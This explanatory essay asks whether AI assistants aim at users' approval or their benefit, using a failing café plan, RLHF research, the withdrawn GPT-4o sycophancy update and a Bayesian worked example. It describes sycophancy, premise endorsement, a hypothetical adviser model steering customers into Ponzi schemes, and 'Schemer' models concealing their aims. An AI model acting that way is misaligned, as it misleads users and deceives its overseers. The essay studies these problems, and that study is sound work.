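# Does an AI assistant aim at the user's approval or the user's benefit? How to tell, and why the answer decides whether it is aligned

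## Why one helpful answer has two explanations

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a network that learned to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing and that its developers then trained further to give answers people find useful. People often explain an assistant's answer by naming the goal it was trying to achieve, and most good answers can be explained by either of two goals. The assistant may be trying to benefit the user, which means serving the user's interests whether or not the user likes the answer. Or it may be trying to win the user's approval, which means a favourable reaction such as a high rating, thanks or another visit.

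Suppose a user who plans to open a café asks an assistant to review the business plan, and the plan is good. The rent is affordable, the customer forecast is modest, and there is money in reserve for a slow first winter. The assistant replies that the plan is sound and explains why. The answer pleases the user. It also helps them, because they can sign the lease with more confidence and know which parts of the plan matter most. An assistant would give this answer whether it aimed only at the user's benefit or only at their approval.

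Now suppose the plan is bad. The café has twenty seats, sells nothing to take away, opens for ten hours a day and needs 400 customers a day to break even. Every seat would need a new customer every half hour from opening to closing. The useful answer is to point this out. The answer most likely to earn a thumbs-up, at least that afternoon, may well be that the idea is exciting and the user should go ahead. This is a divergent case, one where the answer most likely to win approval differs from the answer that would most benefit the user. The difference isn't always clear-cut, because some users would thank the assistant for catching the mistake.

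We can call the explanation in terms of benefit the benefit reading and its rival the approval reading.

### How approval enters training

The approval explanation is worth taking seriously because approval plays a large part in how developers build assistants. In a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Nobody can rate all the answers that training requires, so developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

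OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a model already trained on text, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals. In choosing these signals, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The score can therefore reflect both benefit and approval, and the two often rise together, as when a correct answer to a tax question scores well on all four criteria.

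OpenAI wrote that account because an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had gone wrong. The update, released in late April 2025, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Before launch, its evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI concluded that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main signal holding this tendency in check.

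Users' liking for such answers extends beyond one release. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated more agreeable answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), an agreeable answer passes the usual measures of helpfulness because it looks cooperative and kind.

### Sycophancy and flattery

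Sycophancy is the usual word for what the April update did. It means agreeing with, praising or affirming a user more than the facts or the user's interests support. Flattery, which is unearned praise of a person or their work, is one form of it.

The assistant could be sycophantic to the café owner without flattering them. If the owner asks for a marketing calendar to bring in those 400 customers a day, and the assistant writes one without mentioning the seats, it has built on a faulty assumption that it should have questioned. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls this premise endorsement and classes it as a subtle kind of sycophancy.

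By the same paper's account, warmth, praise and encouragement are sycophantic only when they could misguide the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes a similar approach with a test called SycoDrift, which labels the validity of each of the user's claims, among other things, so that a grader can separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correction. Accurate praise for the good café plan would not be sycophantic under either approach. However, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes the meaning of the term as contested.

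Part of the trouble is that in everyday English, calling someone a sycophant accuses them of a motive. Merriam-Webster defines a sycophant as someone who praises powerful people "in order to gain their approval", and the Cambridge definition adds insincerity and the hope of some advantage. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected definitions like these when they built the questionnaire for rating chatbots described in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. Participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot, then rated how far they agreed with statements about the chatbot. The team dropped statements about sincerity and naturalness because the ratings for them were too erratic. The final eight statements cover such things as supporting the user's viewpoint, excessive flattery and enthusiasm. But one of them is about whether the chatbot put getting into the user's good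 graces first, which concerns its aim, and participants had only the transcript to go on. Their answers record how the chatbot came across and could easily be wrong about what produced its words.

"Sycophancy" is safer as a name for the behaviour, whatever the motive. A popular technical definition, which Rehani and colleagues credit to Sharma and colleagues, already uses the word this way, for a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. An assistant that praises the bad café plan has behaved sycophantically whether it was seeking approval or had failed to divide 400 by 20.

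### Reading a goal off behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defended describing a thing by what it is "after" because such descriptions predict behavior well. His defense is relevant to an AI assistant, since speaking this way about software can sound like a category mistake. Sometimes the practical way to predict a thing is through physics, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Sometimes it is easier to rely on the design, as when someone says when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. And sometimes the best method is to treat the thing as a rational agent, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.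 People constantly use this method on each other, and it also works on a chess computer, which will leave an opponent's knight alone because it "knows" that taking the knight would lose it a rook.

To apply this method to the bad café plan, we assume the assistant believes that the seats cannot hold the customers and that the user is hoping for good news. If it wants to benefit the user, we predict that it will warn them. If it wants approval instead, we predict that it will probably praise the plan. When the plan is good and the assistant knows it, both desires lead to the same answer. An explanation of behaviour in terms of what a system is trying to achieve is called a goal attribution.

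OpenAI's staff used both the intentional stance and a design explanation in their post about the April update. They wrote that it "aimed to please the user", and elsewhere they explained the behaviour by the balance of reward signals. Both descriptions can be correct. The explanation from reward signals is more useful to an engineer who has to repair the model, while describing the model as aiming to please is a quicker way to guess how it will respond to the next business plan.

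According to interpretivism, a system has whatever goals the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it, so there is no real contrast between an assistant having a goal and it merely being convenient to talk as if it did. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who call the view "interpretationism", give three criteria for a good interpretation: its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails, since nobody can say independently when an apple would want that. Saying that a person buys coffee because they want coffee does much better, since it predicts, for instance, that they will stop after several cups and may want more the next day. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, if interpretationism is true, there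 is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions too. They add that this requires neither consciousness nor sentience.

Many philosophers reject the view. Its two most prominent defenders, Dennett and Donald Davidson, accepted as a consequence that incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which of them is correct (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). This consequence bears directly on the café.

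### Motive and the word "aligned"

Safety researchers want AI systems to be aligned, and on one influential definition alignment takes more than good conduct, so the choice between the readings matters. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used a more specific name for this property, intent alignment.

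The important word is "trying". Christiano wrote that he was describing the assistant's motives, and that more knowledge or ability would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. If A buys apples for H because A thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. Similarly, an assistant that tries to help the café owner and overlooks the seating problem is aligned, even though its advice is poor. An assistant that notices the problem but keeps quiet to please the owner is not aligned, at least if the owner wants the café to survive. If the assistant praised the good plan accurately, but only because praise pleases the user, its advice was right even though it may never have been trying to give the right advice.

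Christiano acknowledged that the definition is "extremely imprecise". He thought it unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and he warned against equating a system's motives with the objective that training optimised. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it. By the same reasoning, an assistant does not necessarily seek approval just because RLHF rewards it. Christiano found "what H wants" even harder to pin down than "trying". The café owner, for example, wants both good news this afternoon and a solvent business next year.

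Developers also state some of their hopes in terms of motive. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with practical wisdom, and says it generally prefers cultivating these to setting strict rules. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising its models' responses for user benefit and not for revenue, which is a promise about the company's own intentions. Neither statement is evidence of what the finished models pursue.

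*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra's 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives the best-known illustration of why checking is hard. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, look after the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. With no CVs or references, the child has to rely on whatever interview or work trial an eight-year-old can devise. Some applicants are Saints, who want to look out for the child's long-term interests. Some are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are Schemers, who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

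The child could ask each candidate to explain a strategy and hire the one who makes the most sense, but an eight-year-old cannot tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. The child could pick the candidate whose decisions most resemble the child's own, but then the company would be run the way an eight-year-old would run it. Or the child could put several candidates in charge for a while and keep whoever seemed to make things go best, judging by happiness or the money in the bank. A Saint might pass that trial, but so might a Sycophant who knows that the child watches the bank balance, or a Schemer who is waiting to get the job.

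The child stands for the people who train a model, and the hiring process stands for training, which selects mainly on outward behaviour. Cotra imagines a financial adviser model that people rate highly whenever its customers seem to be getting richer. It could end up steering those customers into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay high returns while losing money. Once people notice, they can penalise the behaviour, but she thought it very unclear whether the model would then become a Saint or get better at hiding what it was doing.

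Cotra uses the capitalised "Sycophant" to name a motive, whereas "sycophancy" describes behaviour. Her Sycophant aims at the user's approval, and her Saint aims at the user's benefit. Her Schemer also seeks approval, but as a means to another goal.

The judge in the analogy is an eight-year-old, about as helpless as a judge could be. A café owner is an adult who can check the arithmetic once somebody points to it and will soon find out whether the seats fill. Cotra acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect and reported that some optimists find it too anthropomorphic, because they expect advanced models to act more like tools, or mostly out of habit, and less like people with long-term plans. If they are right, neither reading may describe an assistant very well.

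Anyone who can see only an assistant's answers therefore needs to find out what evidence would favour one explanation over the other, and what depends on the result. Praise for the good plan is little help because both explanations predict it, and a simple probability calculation can show how little. The response to the bad plan looks more useful as evidence, although an assistant might also give a warning because it has learned that users reward candour. Which explanation is right may not matter to the owner of the good plan, but it could determine whether the assistant tells a later user about a flaw in their plan that neither the user nor the people who rate answers would notice.

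## What each goal predicts, and how little ordinary answers decide

The two readings are too loose to test as they stand, because each can explain a reply that seems to favor the other. A warning about the café's seats can be read as a bid for the owner's respect, and praise as encouragement for a nervous beginner. So we have to say what each goal predicts before looking at the reply, which means specifying whose approval the assistant is after, when it hopes to get it, and what counts as a benefit.

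### Whose approval, and when

An assistant trained with RLHF has at least three judges: the user, the paid raters who score answers during development, and the reward model that stands in for those raters.

When people complain that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, most have in mind the user's immediate approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured this kind of approval separately from accuracy. They tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth had no such instructions. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the merits-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. In the user studies, 398 people either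 discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had drafted. Participants found the merits-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. There was no detectable difference in the quality of the finished emails.

However, the sycophantic versions did no better with users than the version without instructions. An assistant that aimed only at the owner's reaction today would therefore have good reason to soften the warning or leave it out, but little reason to gush. The users in these studies weren't about to sign a lease, though, and someone who was might take bad news better.

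A paid rater neither owns nor hopes to own a café, so whether they prefer the warning depends largely on whether they divide 400 by 20. Raters may take more care than users because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, a company can monitor the people it hires, while users have no incentive to choose carefully between two answers and may click at random. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no real preference, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or construct one on the spot from available cues. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who has to construct an opinion about somebody else's café will probably judge the answers by their tone and thoroughness.

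The reward model inherits some of its raters' biases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models that imitate human judgement favoured longer answers, and human and model judges shared several biases. An assistant that aimed at the reward model's score would probably write the café owner a long, confident review. Whether the review mentioned the seats would depend on what raters had rewarded in similar cases.

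These judges can disagree about the same kind of behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such behaviour. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose the best. Giving it more answers to choose from made little difference to how often its choice was disempowering. So users tended to favour the behaviour while the reward model was roughly neutral, although the comparison is between real conversations and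 artificial prompts.

When an answer is judged matters at least as much as who judges it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about product details that only it could see. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot out of 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The rating of a chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65, while that of one trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account went from 3.69 to 3.71. Nobody could have told from the first ratings which chatbot was misleading its customers, but the regret rate was 64% for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the other.

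Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, found something similar outside the laboratory in a study of just eight people. Participants installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again after a related email arrived, about 44 hours later on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

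An assistant that wanted the café owner's approval a year from now would therefore have a strong reason to give the warning today. But that incentive works only if the owner finds out that the plan was bad and connects this with the advice, instead of blaming the landlord or the weather. In the data that Sharma and colleagues examined, conversations in which users had visibly taken on false beliefs still got better ratings than average. Ratings fell well below average where users had acted on what the assistant gave them, often with signs of regret. The owner's later approval is also more likely to fall after bad praise than to rise after a good warning, because an owner who heeds the warning never opens the café and so never sees the failure it prevented.

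The table gives the reply to the bad plan that each version of the approval goal predicts.

| Judge | Approval now | Approval once the results are known |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Warm encouragement, with the seats left out or barely mentioned | The warning, if the owner will connect the failure with the advice |
| A paid rater | The warning if the rater does the division, otherwise an assured and thorough-looking review | The warning, if someone shows the rater how the café did |
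| A reward model | Whatever raters rewarded in similar cases, probably at length | The warning, if the ratings it learned from came after the outcomes |

### What counts as a benefit

"Benefit" is ambiguous too. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguished several things an AI system might serve, including a person's instructions, intentions and preferences. For the café, three are enough: what the owner asks for, what they would want if informed, and their welfare.

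If benefit means doing what the owner asks, the prediction depends on the wording. An assistant asked to "review my plan" would give the warning, but one asked to "write me a marketing calendar" that took the request literally would write the calendar and never mention the seats. An approval-seeking assistant might do the same, so this version of benefit is hard to distinguish from approval in the case where we need them to differ. Few people would defend it as an aim. Gabriel reported a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against systems that follow instructions with extreme literalness.

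Inferring what people want from their clicks does not help either. A goal of giving people what their clicks favour is close to an approval goal, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that such preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to what people can get).

The informed version is what I would want "if I were rational and informed", in the words of *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024). It predicts that the assistant will give the warning whether the owner has asked for a review or a marketing calendar, since almost anyone who understood the arithmetic would want to hear about it before signing a lease.

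This is close to approval after the results, but they differ in two ways. First, later approval can depend on when the person is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) acknowledges this problem with a related standard, reflective endorsement, which judges a whole course of events by the preferences the person holds at the end of it. Asked during the opening month, with friends filling the seats, the café owner might endorse the praise. Second, an assistant that wants approval next year can get it either by giving good advice now or by persuading the owner next year that the failure was the landlord's fault. That excuse would not help an assistant that aims at what the informed owner would want.

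An assistant that served the owner's welfare, meaning how well the owner's life goes, would also give the warning in the ordinary case. Welfare and informed wants predict different answers if the owner has done the sums, can afford the loss and still wants to run a café for a year. An assistant that served informed wants would then help with the menu, while one that served welfare might go on arguing. Sharma and colleagues would object to the arguing, because they hold that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions.

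From here on, "approval" means the owner's approval today, and "benefit" means what the owner would want if informed. These two goals differ sharply over the bad plan, which makes them easy to tell apart but also makes any test built on them look better than it is. It would be much harder to show that an assistant was aiming at the owner's approval next year.

### Ends and means

An assistant could also have both goals, with one serving the other. It could seek the user's benefit as a means to approval, as a garage owner may do honest repairs because they bring customers back. Such an assistant would warn the café owner because people tend to be grateful to whoever saved them money. Alternatively, an assistant that wanted the café to do well might treat the owner's thanks as evidence that its advice had been useful, much as a teacher watches students' faces to see whether an explanation is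 working.

An assistant that aims at the user's approval and one that aims at the user's benefit will both warn the user about a flaw in a plan, and both will pay attention to how people react, so a transcript of one good conversation will rarely show which goal an assistant has. They behave differently when approval stops depending on benefit. If the user will never find out about the flaw, an assistant that helps in order to be thanked has no reason to mention it. If the user thanks everybody for everything, an assistant that uses thanks as evidence of benefit should discount them and check the plan some other way, whereas one that wants thanks for their own sake has no reason to check.

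Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal test of intention. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would put the watering can away, so making them grow was what she intended. In general, suppose an agent chose action *a* when it could have chosen *b*. It intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made *b* at least as good:

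expected value of *a* ≤ expected value of *b* with the outcome guaranteed

The definition allows for a set of outcomes as well as a single one, and requires that no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. This requirement keeps side effects from counting as intended. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, but he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew it would burn.

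In the test, the owner will be equally pleased whatever the assistant replies. If an assistant that praised the bad plan wanted only approval, a warning would now serve it as well as praise, so by the definition it praised the plan to win approval. An assistant that warned the owner could have had several goals. If it wanted the owner to avoid the loss, it still has reason to warn, because an owner who hears only praise will still sign the lease. If it wanted gratitude, it no longer needs to warn. If it treated approval as evidence, it still warns, because a reaction that is certain in advance carries no information about the seats.

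Under the definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. To find out which of two intended outcomes is the end, we have to guarantee each one separately. We have just guaranteed approval. To guarantee benefit, suppose the owner's accountant is certain to raise the seating problem tomorrow, before the lease is signed. An assistant that only wants the owner to avoid the loss can leave it to the accountant, but one that wants gratitude still has a reason to tell the owner first, since people thank whoever brings them the news.

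Because an outside observer cannot look up the value an assistant expects from each reply, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, which is to change the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed and see whether the behaviour changes. In their test of GPT-4, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 said yes to the aspirin, provided they weren't allergic. This change suggests that GPT-4 gave the first reply to get the user to seek help.

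For the café, one could add to the prompt that the owner has already given the conversation five stars and cannot change the rating. If the praise then turns into a warning, that is good evidence that the praise was meant to win the rating. Unchanged praise is harder to interpret, because an approval-seeking assistant that is sure of its rating has no reason to flatter but also no reason to warn, and may carry on as before. To prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition, Ward and colleagues have to assume that an agent faced with a tie abandons its earlier choice. They also assume that the agent would make the best choice under every change in its circumstances, and they say it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

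The test can also mislead when someone acts for several reasons at once. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single reason would have been enough. If we guarantee only that her friends will think well of her whether or not she gives, she may still give for the other two reasons, and we could wrongly conclude that her friends' opinion didn't matter to her. Similarly, an assistant might praise a plan partly to get a good rating and partly because it believes encouragement is good for people. To detect this, a tester would have to guarantee both the rating and the benefit together, whatever the assistant says.

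The sentence that provides the guarantee may also affect the answer in other ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text that gave instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. Telling an assistant that its rating is fixed could likewise change its answer for an unintended reason, for instance by making the exchange look like a test. A changed answer should therefore only shift our confidence in one reading or the other, by an amount we can calculate.

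### How far one answer should move us

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Write A for the hypothesis that the assistant aims at approval, B for the hypothesis that it aims at benefit, and *x* for the answer we have observed. Then

P(A | *x*) = P(*x* | A) × P(A) / P(*x*)

where P(A | *x*) is the probability of A given the answer, P(*x* | A) is the probability that an approval-seeking assistant would give that answer, and P(A) is the probability we gave to A beforehand. The same formula holds for B. If we divide one by the other, P(*x*) cancels, and what remains is

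P(A | *x*) / P(B | *x*) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(*x* | A) / P(*x* | B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how strongly we favoured one goal over the other before seeing the answer, and they come mostly from what we know about how the developers trained the assistant. The answer affects the calculation only through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is under one goal than under the other.

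The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant shown a good plan praises it with probability 0.95, whether it aims at the user's approval or the user's benefit. The likelihood ratio for praise is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so praise doesn't change our odds on which goal the assistant has. Criticism of a good plan has probability 0.05 under both goals, so it doesn't change the odds either. Even a thousand such answers leave the odds unchanged, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 1.

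The two probabilities may not be exactly equal. If an approval-seeker praises good plans slightly more often, at 0.96, and the assistant praised 950 of a thousand good plans and criticised 50, the record would favour benefit by about 3.4 to 1. Even this modest result depends on knowing both probabilities to within a hundredth, and nobody knows them that precisely.

Suppose that an assistant aiming at benefit answers frankly about the bad plan with probability 0.9, and one aiming at approval does so with probability 0.2. Otherwise they flatter. The probabilities aren't 1 and 0 because each assistant pursues its goal imperfectly. The one aiming at benefit may overlook the seats, and the one aiming at approval may guess that this owner likes straight talk.

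| Answer to the bad plan | If the goal is approval | If the goal is benefit | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 to 1 for approval |
| Frank | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 1 for benefit |

From even odds, one flattering answer raises the probability of the approval goal to 89%, while one frank answer raises the probability of the benefit goal to 82%. Flattery is the stronger evidence because a flattering answer from a helper is rarer than a frank answer from a flatterer. Someone who initially thought benefit four times as likely as approval would, after one flattering answer, favor approval by only 2 to 1. Each flattering answer multiplies the odds of approval by 8, and each frank one divides them by 4.5. From even odds, two flattering answers and one frank one therefore give 8 × 8 / 4.5, or about 14 to 1 for approval.

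People seem to weigh evidence about motives in roughly this way. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues showed 20 adults short animations of a large figure and a small one moving around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. Viewers judged whether the large figure wanted to reach one of the objects, help the small figure or hinder it. The researchers also applied a model based on Bayes' rule to the same scenes. In the model, a helper valued whatever the other figure valued, minus its own effort, and a hinderer gave the other's successes a negative value. Figures could choose imperfectly, but better moves were more probable. The model's estimates of when the large figure was helping correlated closely with people's judgements, at 0.86.

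In one scene the large figure wanders over both the flower and the tree for seven frames, which fits either a social goal or an interest in the objects. In the eighth frame it moves down and blocks the small figure's path, which shows that its goal is social. Praise for a good business plan is ambiguous in the same way, because an assistant would give it whether it aimed at the user's approval or the user's benefit.

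### How long the wait is

Suppose an observer reads an assistant's ordinary conversations, and 1 in 100 of them involves something like the bad plan (this number is also invented). How many must the observer read before the odds reach 20 to 1 for the true goal?

Likelihood ratios multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. We can then calculate the average evidence that one bad plan provides for the true goal.

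If the true goal is approval: 0.8 × ln 8 − 0.2 × ln 4.5 ≈ 1.36

If the true goal is benefit: 0.9 × ln 4.5 − 0.1 × ln 8 ≈ 1.15

Some terms are subtracted because an assistant sometimes gives the answer typical of the other goal, which shifts the odds toward the wrong goal. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing that by the average gain per bad plan gives 2.2 bad plans if the goal is approval and 2.6 if it is benefit. At one bad plan per hundred conversations, that is about 220 conversations for approval and 260 for benefit.

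These figures describe the average rate at which evidence comes in. The actual wait is somewhat longer because the observer can only stop after a whole number of bad plans, not after 2.2. If the observer starts from even odds and stops the first time the odds for the true goal reach 20 to 1, the average wait is about 306 conversations when the goal is approval and 276 when it is benefit, which reverses the earlier order. A single answer is never enough, since it gives at most 8 to 1. Two flattering answers in a row give 64 to 1, far more than the observer needs, while two frank ones give 20.25 to 1, which is only just enough.

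The nearest measurement for checking the guess of 1 in 100 comes from Sharma and colleagues, who classified 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The most common severe form, a risk of seriously distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations. The estimates of 220 and 260 would fall to about 27 and 33 if the rate of divergent cases were 8%, and rise to about 2,900 and 3,400 if it were 0.076%.

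Neither rate measures quite what the observer needs. The classifiers looked for exchanges that could mislead or displace the user's own judgement, so they would normally miss a bad plan that Claude had frankly criticised, which is exactly the kind of case that would help. The difference between topics is probably more useful. An observer could read coding sessions for a very long time before finding a case that bears on the question, but might find several in a morning of reading relationship advice. A tester can produce such cases almost immediately by writing bad plans on purpose.

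### Where the sum can go wrong

The calculation counts each bad plan as independent evidence. Suppose a tester sends ten café plans with the same seating problem and gets ten flattering replies. Multiplying their ratios gives 8 to the tenth power, or about a billion to one in favor of approval. But if the assistant handles all ten the same way, for example because it never checks seating against customer numbers, the last nine replies were predictable from the first, whatever its goal. The ratio is then nearer 8 to 1. Ten different flaws in ten different kinds of plan would be much stronger evidence.

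The likelihoods are also hard to know. The 0.2 is a guess about how often an approval-seeking assistant would be frank, which depends on what it expects this owner to like. If many owners reward candour, the true figure might be 0.7. A frank answer would then favour benefit by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, and the estimate of 260 conversations would rise to about 2,600. An observer who kept using 0.2 would pass 20 to 1 after two frank answers, when the evidence justified less than 2 to 1. It also matters whose approval the assistant seeks, and when. If it seeks the owner's approval a year from now, the probability of a frank answer could be close to 0.9, and the bad plan would be nearly as uninformative as the good one.

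This form of Bayes' rule also assumes that approval and benefit are the only possible explanations. After two flattering answers, it gives odds of 64 to 1 for approval, even if both came from an assistant that wanted to help but couldn't do the division. It also leaves out an assistant that gives some weight to each goal.

The arithmetic mistake is one example of a wider problem that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Dennett's intentional stance links wants, beliefs and actions, and if we know any two we can often work out the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so infer its beliefs from its actions, but we are unsure of both the wants and the beliefs of a language model. An assistant that praises the bad plan may want approval and know that there are too few seats, or it may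 want to help and believe that there are enough. The invented probabilities hide this ambiguity because the single number for each goal already includes an assumption about what the assistant believes.

More observation does not always solve the problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. In their framework, a system counts as having a goal and a set of beliefs if its behaviour is the best way to pursue that goal in the world those beliefs describe. Even this theorist will generally find many combinations of goal and belief that fit. In the café case, an assistant might want approval and believe that every owner eventually traces the outcome back to the advice. Its replies to both good and bad plans could be the same as those of an assistant that wants the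 owner to avoid the loss. Each reply would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the evidence would never reach 20 to 1. To tell the two assistants apart, a tester would have to change the belief, for example with an owner who has sold the café to a stranger, is leaving the country and will never hear how it did.

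## What the training process makes likely

When both goals predict the same replies, seeing those replies doesn't change the odds of one goal over the other, so the starting odds matter a good deal. We have to estimate them from what we know about the assistant's training. Training is more likely to have produced a goal that raised the model's ratings than one that lowered them, so we need to know what kinds of replies earned high ratings.

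### What raters preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the answer in 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected. (This paper is older than the study of disempowerment, which has the same first author.) A crowdworker had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite and which better matched the user's beliefs. From these comparisons the researchers tried to predict the crowdworker's choice:

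P(first reply preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if the first reply has more of a feature, −1 if the second does and 0 if they tie. α is the feature's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that a response would be chosen, though not always the best. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

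Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a curt correction 95% of the time. The curt correction explained nothing, though, so it might have lost to almost any full paragraph. The reward model usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also mostly preferred the explained correction, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't being flattered, so they seem to have chosen wrong answers because those answers were well argued.

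Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several replies from an earlier model, repeated mistakes became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

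Those results cover models from 2023 and one set of ratings. In October 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared three sets of ratings and accounted for whether the user was right. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one.

| Users' claims | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
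|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
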